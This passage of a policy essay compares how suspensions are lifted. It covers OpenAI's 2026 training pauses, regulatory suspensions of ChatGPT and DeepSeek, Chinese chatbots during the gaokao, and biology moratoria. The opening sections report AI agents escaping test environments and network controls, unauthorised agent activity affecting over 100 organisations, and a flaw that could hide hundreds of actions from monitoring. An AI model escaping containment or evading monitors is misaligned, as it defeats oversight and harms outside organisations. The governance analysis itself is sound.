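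In the meantime, OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to break out of its new, offline test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses, and its maintainers have since released a corrected version. The agents could clearly find real faults, but a search that keeps turning up new ones suggests that more remain, so anyone judging whether to allow a restart would want to know how many the last few rounds had found.

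OpenAI did not restart the run where the incident happened. Qianlong reported that the company planned to begin a new run with more measures to keep the model on its task, although the old run had already penalised escapes of this kind. OpenAI lost the work it had put into the old run, and a company that only wanted to look careful would probably have kept that run.

### Why OpenAI had to stop twice

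The second escape came only 33 days after OpenAI described its new safeguards. Kahn concludes that the first set of improvements was not enough, and OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network controls. The company had restarted some work under a standard that its systems could pass and still fail in much the same way as before.

But the monitoring worked far better in September than in July. It raised an alert within 15 minutes of the escape, and reviewers received it three minutes later. Before the summer, OpenAI had been missing such events. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed its models' past activity, acknowledged dozens more incidents and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A similar escape in the spring might have gone unnoticed and so led to no pause.

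The number of times a company pauses is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, because a developer that never looks for escapes will never find a reason to stop. If a joint agreement suspended whichever party reported an incident, it would punish the one with the best monitoring and reward its rivals for not looking. The parties could avoid this by requiring the same monitoring of everyone and treating promptly reported incidents more leniently than hidden ones.

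OpenAI's role as its own judge is harder to assess. It stopped twice without an order from any government, disclosed the second incident within days, and accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research, which suggests it cared about more than its lead. But its first decision to restart relied on tests that had missed a gap, and outsiders could do little to check the second decision. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards it was using, but BNN Bloomberg reported that they had not verified the fixes.

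This may be tolerable when a company pauses alone. But in a joint suspension, B has to decide whether to restart without being able to tell whether the self-assessment it was given is honest or lenient.

One developer might not know that another had restarted. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and explained how on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A rival that learned of the restart from that post would have begun its own run at least 22 days later. OpenAI broke no agreement, because it had not promised anyone notice, but the delay shows that a restart could go unnoticed for weeks if outsiders depend on announcements.

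### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A fault ten days earlier had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, lacked a legal basis for training on it, and did not check whether users were old enough. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

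The two sides met by video on 5 April, and a week later the Garante published a list of requirements with deadlines. Before returning, OpenAI had to explain its use of data, choose a different legal basis for training, give people ways to object and to correct errors, and ask users their age, all by 30 April. It could finish a public information campaign and a system for verifying age after returning. Of the six cases, this one had the clearest published condition for resuming.

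OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, two days before the deadline. The Garante judged the company's response, welcoming the changes but continuing its investigation. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal. The return was therefore provisional, since the Garante let the service run while it took another 20 months to decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. This approach is reasonable when an authority can correct the harm later.

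Rivals had little chance to benefit. Google did not yet offer its chatbot, Bard, in the European Union, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which stayed available, ran on OpenAI's model. Many Italians also got around the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools for evading online restrictions more. A suspension in one country can lose much of its effect if the service is still running in others.

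### DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission began asking the Chinese company DeepSeek about how it handled data in January 2025, shortly after the company's chatbot became popular worldwide. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had partly neglected Korean law. On the commission's recommendation, it withdrew its app from Korean app stores on 15 February. This stopped new downloads from those stores, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

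The commission asked DeepSeek to comply with Korean privacy law and worked out the specific requirements while the app was unavailable. On 24 April it reported that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The commission told DeepSeek to delete those prompts, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and publish a privacy policy in Korean. The app returned to the app stores on 28 April with a revised policy, after a suspension of just over ten weeks. As in Italy, the company was allowed to report on some of the changes after the app returned.

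ChatGPT and other rivals kept operating during the suspension. ChatGPT's Korean audience grew quickly that spring, but probably more because of a new image generator that became very popular in late March than because of DeepSeek's absence. DeepSeek's use in Korea had also fallen from its first peak before the app was withdrawn, so the suspension's effect on DeepSeek can't be isolated from the figures.

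Both privacy regulators had an easier task than anyone judging a dangerous AI model would. An official can check that a privacy policy contains the required terms, or try the form users fill in to object. Neither regulator had to estimate how often a rare failure would occur, or worry that the system behaved differently when it recognised a test. They reopened these services within weeks, but this is weak evidence that anyone could restart AI systems as quickly after the attack on the hospital.

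### Chinese chatbots during the 2025 entrance exam

China's national university entrance exam, the gaokao, took place from 7 to 10 June 2025, with more than 13 million students registered. During exam hours, several competing companies stopped their chatbots from answering photographed questions. Tencent and Moonshot switched off photo recognition in Yuanbao and Kimi, while Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao refused to help with pictures of exam papers. Some of the apps told users the restriction was meant to keep the exam fair.

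The companies made no joint announcement. They may have agreed among themselves, followed an official instruction, or each concluded that no Chinese company could risk being the one that helped students cheat. The suspension ended with the exam, so nobody had to submit or judge evidence. The rivals had all been off at the same time and could all return together.

The exam suspension is the closest of these cases to a joint suspension. Its end date was known in advance, which should encourage companies to restart before one another. In the earlier 100-day example, companies returned early because the danger had faded. But cheating does as much harm in the last hour of an exam as in the first, so no company reached a point where restarting slightly early was nearly harmless.

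The other conditions also favoured waiting. Anyone could check whether a rival's chatbot had the function on by sending it a photograph, and a company could switch its own back on almost at once if a rival did. In the restart game, F was far below W, because an early return would have won a few hours' use of one feature and angered parents and a government with power over every company involved.

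A suspension over a dangerous capability would have few of these advantages. Everyone knows when an exam ends, but someone has to decide when a dangerous system has been repaired. The chatbots also needed no repair, because their photo function was harmless again once the exams ended. The Chinese case suggests that rivals can wait for each other when the end point is indisputable and they would gain little by breaking the suspension, but it doesn't show how to decide that an AI system has become safe.

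The table sets the six cases side by side.

| Case | Who stopped it | What the judge asked for | Who judged | How it returned | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Anthropic, under a US order | No published standard | US government; Commerce announced the decision | Trusted US users first, then everyone | Kept selling; gains unknown |
| OpenAI, first pause, 2026 | OpenAI | Its own new security rules | OpenAI | Task by task, safety work first | Did not join |
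| OpenAI, second pause, 2026 | OpenAI | A fix and more red-teaming | OpenAI | New run in place of the old one | No joint halt; Anthropic paused some training |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | OpenAI, under the Garante's order | A published list with dates | The Garante | All at once, with some duties left for later | Few alternatives on offer |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | DeepSeek, on official advice | Compliance with privacy law | The privacy commission | New downloads reopened | Carried on |
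| Chinese chatbots, 2025 | Several rivals | Nothing | Nobody; the exam timetable set the end | After exam hours | Stopped too |

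## How moratoria in the life sciences were lifted

The Chinese chatbot companies knew when their suspension would end, because the exam had a timetable. Biologists have several times had the harder task of deciding when to resume work that rival laboratories had jointly stopped because it might be dangerous. Experiments with recombinant DNA and transmissible bird flu later resumed. American funding for experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous resumed in 2017 and stopped again in 2025. Since 2015, scientists have refrained from editing the genes of future children, apart from one serious breach, and nobody has the authority to declare that restraint over.

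### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Most of them used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might escape and spread a toxin gene or DNA from a cancer-causing virus. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. The 11 signatories sat on a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, and several had helped develop the method.

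The signatories described the condition for resuming inconsistently. Early in the letter, they asked scientists to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate methods of preventing the molecules from spreading. At the end, they asked scientists to wait only until "attempts" had been made to evaluate the hazards and some of the open questions had been resolved. The signatories acknowledged that they were judging potential risks, since hardly any data existed.

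But they did set out the next steps, calling for an international meeting early in 1975 and asking the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that they knew a meeting would reconsider it within months.

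About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, seven months into the moratorium, with little new evidence about the hazard. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) acknowledged that biologists knew little about whether laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and even less about how added DNA would affect them. If the participants had insisted on measuring the hazard first, the moratorium might have lasted for years. They focused instead on preventing spread, and agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk.

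| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Ordinary clinical laboratory practice, such as wearing lab coats and not eating at the bench |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure lower than outside, and organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, and rigorously tested weakened organisms |

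The weakened organisms gave laboratories a second barrier in case someone used an airlock improperly. A strain that can't live outside the laboratory should die even if someone carries it out on a sleeve. The participants agreed to make improved strains freely available, so a laboratory that developed the safest one couldn't use it to get ahead of its rivals. They expected these strains soon, but Roy Curtiss's laboratory at the University of Alabama needed about a year to produce a suitable one, and experiments that depended on it had to wait.

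The participants ruled out three kinds of experiment altogether: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning DNA containing toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make harmful products. The rules for restarting covered more work than the moratorium had. The 1974 letter had asked scientists only to think carefully before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but the Asilomar statement required moderate containment if the animal was warm-blooded. The participants wanted the standards to be strictest at the beginning and expected to revise them as they learned more.

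On 23 June 1976, NIH issued guidelines that followed the Asilomar scheme but were stricter in several respects. It could withhold money from a university that ignored them, but it had no such power over private companies. Congress considered more than a dozen bills that would have covered companies too, and passed none.

### Did the scientists judge their own case?

The same profession had called the moratorium, run the conference and written the terms for resuming. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Most participants at Asilomar were molecular biologists who wanted to use the technique, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* notes that the meeting's legacy remains controversial.

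Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then examined the same question independently. On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a moderate-risk laboratory. In July it asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to stop all work at the two higher levels of containment for three months, and later extended the halt. A board of local residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA, heard scientists argue on both sides. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council made this law in February.

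The residents, who had nothing to gain from the research, had reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists doing it. This is some evidence that self-interest had not badly distorted the scientists' judgement. But the residents depended on scientists for their information and were reviewing NIH's stricter version of the rules.

The Cambridge halt also had the weakness of any suspension that binds only some of the laboratories in a field. Laboratories elsewhere carried on, and the Harvard biologist Tom Maniatis moved his cloning work to Cold Spring Harbor in New York. Companies later came to Cambridge, perhaps partly because the city had settled what it would allow. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened a laboratory there in 1982.

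Laboratories began to race once a valuable product was in sight. Teams in San Francisco and at Harvard competed to clone the gene for insulin, which is used to treat diabetes. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) before NIH had certified it. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. In 1978 the Harvard team flew to England to use a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, a former biological weapons centre. But a young company, Genentech, was the first to produce human insulin in bacteria. Its partners had built the gene chemically instead of taking it from human cells, so the company avoided the strictest containment rules.

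The moratorium was not reinstated. From 1978, NIH relaxed its rules as the feared harms did not appear, and nobody is known to have fallen ill from an organism made dangerous by recombinant DNA. That record suggests the risk was lower than scientists feared in 1974. It is weaker evidence that they judged the risk well, because they would have had the same result if they had been careless but lucky. The guidelines were still in force half a century after the emergency, but in August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk work (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

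### Transmissible bird flu, 2012–2013

In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. NIH helped fund both.

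Thirty-nine flu researchers announced on 20 January 2012 that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. Fouchier acknowledged that the organisers had worried that a government might stop the research, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, a report from the University of Minnesota's Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy. Stopping voluntarily also let the researchers decide when to start again.

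The pause lasted a year. In February 2012, participants at a meeting convened by the World Health Organization recommended continuing it until the "relevant authorities" had clarified the safety and security conditions for further work. The researchers agreed. But the recommendation did not specify whether each laboratory could resume once its own country's authorities had decided or had to wait for every country's.

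By October, the leading researchers had settled on the second reading. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) called it "unreasonable" to wait until every country had made a final decision. They agreed that scientists should not restart in countries whose authorities had not yet decided. Dutch advisers had found that the precautions in the Rotterdam laboratory's original permit, an enhanced form of the second-highest containment level, were still adequate. Canada had decided to require the highest level. A laboratory that met the Dutch requirements could therefore fall short of Canada's, and if all countries had to restart together, one that had not yet set its rules could have delayed the rest.

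The researchers ended the pause on 23 January 2013 in a statement with 40 signatures, *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013). They wrote that they had paused to describe the benefits of the work, to describe its precautions, and to give governments time to review their policies. They could achieve the first two aims by publishing articles and giving interviews, and none of the three required anyone to measure the risk.

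CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that the molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision to end the moratorium "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had carried out an independent assessment of the risks and benefits. A *Nature* editorial also noted that this assessment was missing. According to MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*, Fouchier replied that everyone who had signed the pause had also signed the restart, and that all of them thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The agreement of these 40 people is weaker evidence than agreement among 40 unconnected people would be, because they worked in the same field and many depended on the same funders, so their errors were unlikely to be independent.

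### Did the uneven restart cause a race?

The Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume* (2013) reported that the United States, the largest funder of flu research, had not yet settled its rules. Japan was also still reviewing its policy. Fouchier, who headed one of the two leading teams, said his team would resume the work that NIH didn't fund once the laboratory was ready, within a few weeks. Kawaoka, who headed the other, had to wait for the American guidelines.

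The lead was short. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, issued its framework on 21 February, 29 days after the moratorium ended. Fouchier needed some of that time to prepare his laboratory, and his NIH-funded work also had to wait. Individual proposals still had to pass a new review, so some American projects would have waited longer.

There is no sign that the gap led anyone to break the rules or cut corners on safety. Kawaoka had signed the letter that let Fouchier go first. The two teams had started from different strains, one from Indonesia and one from Vietnam, so each could still publish useful results even if the other published first. In the restart game, this means F was not much above M and L not much below it.

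Waiting for the United States would have delayed the Dutch work by about a month, but nobody knew that in January. Fouchier said his group had not waited because it was unclear how long the American decision would take. A deadline might have resolved this uncertainty, for example by letting countries with settled rules go ahead if the others had not decided by the end of March.

The restart lasted less than two years in the United States. In 2014, government laboratories reported a series of accidents, which led officials to stop funding much of this research again.

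### The US funding pause of 2014–2017

In one of those accidents, a laboratory shipped live anthrax that should have been dead. In another, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox, and in a third, deadly H5N1 contaminated samples of a milder flu. None of the accidents involved a virus that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous, but if the country's best laboratories could make such mistakes, they might also let an enhanced virus escape.

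On 17 October 2014, the US government paused funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. Such work is usually called gain-of-function research. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, points out that the term is ambiguous because it can cover any change that gives an organism a new property.

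The pause would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" produced a new policy. This condition was clearer than the one the flu researchers had set, because anyone could tell whether the government had adopted a policy. But it didn't include a safety threshold, which was left to be decided during the process.

The pause initially halted 21 projects. Funding agencies could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security, and NIH eventually exempted ten projects, five on flu and five on MERS. Almost half the projects could therefore resume before the government had decided on a general rule. An emergency exception is reasonable, since vaccine research might save lives during an outbreak. However, NIH was granting exceptions to projects it had chosen to fund.

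Scientists disagreed about what evidence the new policy should be based on. The Cambridge Working Group wanted a quantitative and objective assessment of the risks before laboratories created any more potential pandemic pathogens. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the risks and benefits were difficult to assess accurately because the results of such research are often unexpected.

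The government commissioned the assessment from a private contractor, Gryphon Scientific, which delivered it in April 2016. Too little was known about how often laboratories make mistakes to calculate absolute risks, so Gryphon mostly compared the risk of working with enhanced viruses to that of working with natural ones. Such a comparison can show which experiments are riskiest, but not how much risk is acceptable. In May, the government's biosecurity advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, and that some studies should not go ahead at all because their benefits could not justify their risks.

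The White House published the resulting guidance in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. A department could resume funding only after setting up its own review, which HHS did that December, more than three years after the pause began. No other department followed, so the pause formally stayed in force for them.

### A review that few projects reached

Under the 2017 policy, a project had to meet eight criteria. Some concerned safety, such as whether the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident, and others concerned whether the work was worth doing. The pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, and there could be no safer way to answer the same question equally well. Epstein considers the requirement for a credible source the most important, because without it scientists could create a danger that would never otherwise have existed in order to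 learn how to defend against it.

HHS weakened the scheme slightly. The White House wanted reviewers to confirm that a project met every criterion, but HHS wrote that its reviewers would "consider" the criteria, which might let a strong score on one make up for failing another. Epstein found no evidence on whether this changed any decision.

Over the next seven years, HHS reviewed four projects. The first two, one of them Kawaoka's, had been frozen since 2014, and HHS approved them with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. It funded only the less dangerous parts of the third and rejected the fourth. Four is surprisingly few, given that in a survey Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research never reached the reviewers.

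A strict test achieves little if few projects have to take it. In a joint suspension, A and B would need to take at least as much care in defining which models must pass the restart review as in defining the review itself. Otherwise a developer could rename or slightly alter a suspended model and argue that it was new.

NIH set a numerical danger threshold for one project, research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which it funded after deciding that neither the pause nor the later review applied. The work had to stop if a modified virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. The rule was simple, but NIH relied on the grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance, to report any breach. In 2021 NIH concluded that EcoHealth had not promptly reported a result that should have prompted a review, but EcoHealth disputed this conclusion.

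### The suspension that began in 2025

On 5 May 2025, the day before a revision of the review policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". Agencies paused 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

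The replacement policy appeared on 20 July 2026. The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) bans federal funding for experiments that would have any of seven effects and could seriously harm society. The effects include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Research that only might have such an effect can receive funding after a single independent, government-wide board has checked that it falls outside the ban.

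This restart differs from the one in 2017, when a laboratory could seek approval for a dangerous experiment by showing that its benefits justified the risk. Under the new policy, a laboratory mainly has to show that the experiment isn't banned. Officials should still weigh the benefits when they decide whether the possible harm is serious enough for the ban to apply.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) left the paused projects suspended when it came out, and promised to lift the suspension once agencies had published their guidance and set up the review board. The agencies had 90 days to set up the board and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish the guidance, though another passage of the policy allows 180 days. If officials miss these deadlines, the projects stay paused. Researchers cannot speed this up, because no laboratory result would meet the conditions.

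According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, warned that officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage all research on infectious disease. The article also reports a warning from the American Society for Microbiology that shutting down such broad categories of work would weaken the response to future outbreaks.

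To catch projects that never reach a reviewer, the policy allows the board to audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work falls outside the rules. Scientists who unexpectedly create something covered by the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, and they can lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise or report it. But like the 1976 guidelines, the ban covers only federally funded research. The government acknowledged in the policy that it would need further legislation to stop all such research by American companies and institutions.

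### Editing the genes of future children

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this much easier from 2012. In December 2015, the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organising committee was led by David Baltimore, who had also signed the 1974 letter. The committee concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Laboratory research could continue if nobody used the edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

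A scientific panel could at least try to judge the first condition. For the second, the summit did not specify whose society had to agree, how large a majority would count as consensus, or who would announce it. The organisers had no authority over any government, and nobody could officially declare the condition met even if most people came to approve of editing out a fatal disease. The "strong public buy-in" that the Future of Life Institute wants before anyone builds superintelligence has the same problem.

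Expert bodies then began to describe the condition differently. In February 2017, a committee of the US academies concluded that clinical trials might be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict oversight and with continuing public involvement, but it did not require consensus. Nobody had declared since 2015 that society had reached a consensus, but a scientist seeking permission could now cite a more lenient standard from an equally respected source.

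In November 2018, the biophysicist He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling the CCR5 gene. Other scientists found that he had not reproduced the natural mutation that gives some people resistance, and that the children might carry unintended changes. Safer methods could also have prevented infection. He had judged the benefits for himself and acted alone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

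The experiment became public only after the twins were born. He Jiankui had told a few scientists abroad about his plans, and some had objected, but none had stopped him. A third gene-edited child had been born by December 2019, when a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally.

He Jiankui's breach did not set off a race. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead. He Jiankui had become notorious and was sent to prison, so being first looked unattractive. Other scientists also lost little by waiting, because the twins' birth gave him no product to sell and no lasting technical lead. A suspension can survive a breach if the others have no reason to follow.

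In March 2019, *Nature* published a more definite proposal by 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, who had organised the recombinant DNA letter 45 years earlier. They wanted governments to prohibit all clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice and consulted other countries for perhaps two years, then showed through an open evaluation that the use was justified, and found broad consensus among its own people.

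This proposal would solve part of the problem of authority, because a national government has recognised ways, such as a vote or a law, to decide that its own people agree. But a child born with edited genes in one country carries them everywhere, and a permissive country could allow what the rest of the world rejected. The proposal also left each government to judge whether its own consultation had been adequate.

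Governments did not adopt the moratorium on heritable genome editing as a treaty, and most of the restraint comes from national laws. In a 2020 survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few with exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has used its annual spending laws since 2015 to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would do this. Congress has kept renewing the bar, but it lapses without renewal, so the default rule favours those who want to proceed.

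In May 2025, three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. It is easier to verify that ten years have passed than that a consensus exists, but the passage of time alone wouldn't make the technique safe. Commercial pressure has also grown. By late 2025, at least two American start-ups were working towards editing embryos, and one of them, Preventive, had raised about $30 million. Preventive said it would not attempt a pregnancy until research had established safety. If a company comes to believe its method is safe, it will have investors waiting for a return, which He Jiankui's potential imitators in 2019 did not.

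The four suspensions ended, or failed to end, in quite different ways:

| Suspension | Who could end it | What they relied on | Who restarted first | Did the restart hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Scientists at Asilomar; NIH then set binding rules for its grants | Containment matched to estimated risk | Laboratories with suitable containment | Yes, and NIH later relaxed the rules |
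| Transmissible H5N1, 2012–2013 | The researchers, where national rules allowed | Reviews of precautions, with no independent risk study | Countries with settled rules | In the US, until October 2014 |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014–2017 | The White House and each department | A commissioned study, expert advice and a new review | Projects with exemptions | Until May 2025 |
| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | Nobody internationally | Safety and an undefined consensus | He Jiankui, in breach | No authorised restart |

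### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI, like these fields, has few serious participants. Eleven scientists could draft the recombinant DNA letter, and 39 could pause most of the leading bird flu work, because researchers in each field knew each other and could see who was missing. A handful of AI developers could agree just as quickly. But unlike AI developers, the biologists were not selling competing products, so they could publish joint decisions to stop and later to restart with little fear of an antitrust suit.

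NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants from universities that ignored them, and most biologists couldn't work without those grants. Nobody has that power over AI developers, which raise their money from investors and customers. The closest equivalent to NIH may be the cloud companies that supply developers with computing power, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models or invest in companies that do. The NIH guidelines and the later gain-of-function policies worked through federal funding, so they had little power over companies that paid for their own research. Separate federal rules for listed pathogens, such as anthrax, apply regardless of who pays for the work, as Epstein notes. Rules for frontier AI would also have to cover privately funded work, because private funding is the norm there.

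A short lead also has a different value here. A month's head start might have let Fouchier publish earlier, but ten days of running without B could bring A lasting revenue from customers who never went back to B. The bird flu labs restarted at different times without a race, but that is therefore weak evidence that A and B could do the same. The contest for insulin is a better guide because a valuable product was at stake, and one team used a plasmid before NIH had certified it.

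The government could leave gain-of-function projects frozen for three years without patients or businesses noticing, because nobody outside the laboratories relied on them from day to day. If A switched off its assistant, millions of customers would notice within minutes, including some who had built their work around it. Their complaints would push officials to allow it back quickly, and might also push them to write a clear test for restarting. Tuberculosis researchers have had too little public attention to demand such a test.

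Matching containment to estimated risk is the most useful idea for training and internal research, where a developer can limit what a system can reach. A public chatbot is harder to contain because strangers are meant to use it. Even in research, developers need to test the barriers. Berg and colleagues required scientists to test weakened bacteria rigorously before relying on them, and OpenAI's agents twice got past network controls that the company had trusted.

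AI developers also lack a good equivalent of the weakened bacterium, which was useful in the laboratory but harmless outside it. A model without dangerous skills might be safe even if it escaped, but an agent needs much the same programming ability to be useful as it would need to break into another computer.

NIH could relax its rules in the late 1970s partly because researchers were still using much the same bacteria and methods, so each safe year was evidence that the next would be safe too. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so a year of safe operation with one model is only weak evidence about its successor. A and B could begin with strict limits and loosen them, as the biologists did, but they might have to tighten them again for each new model.
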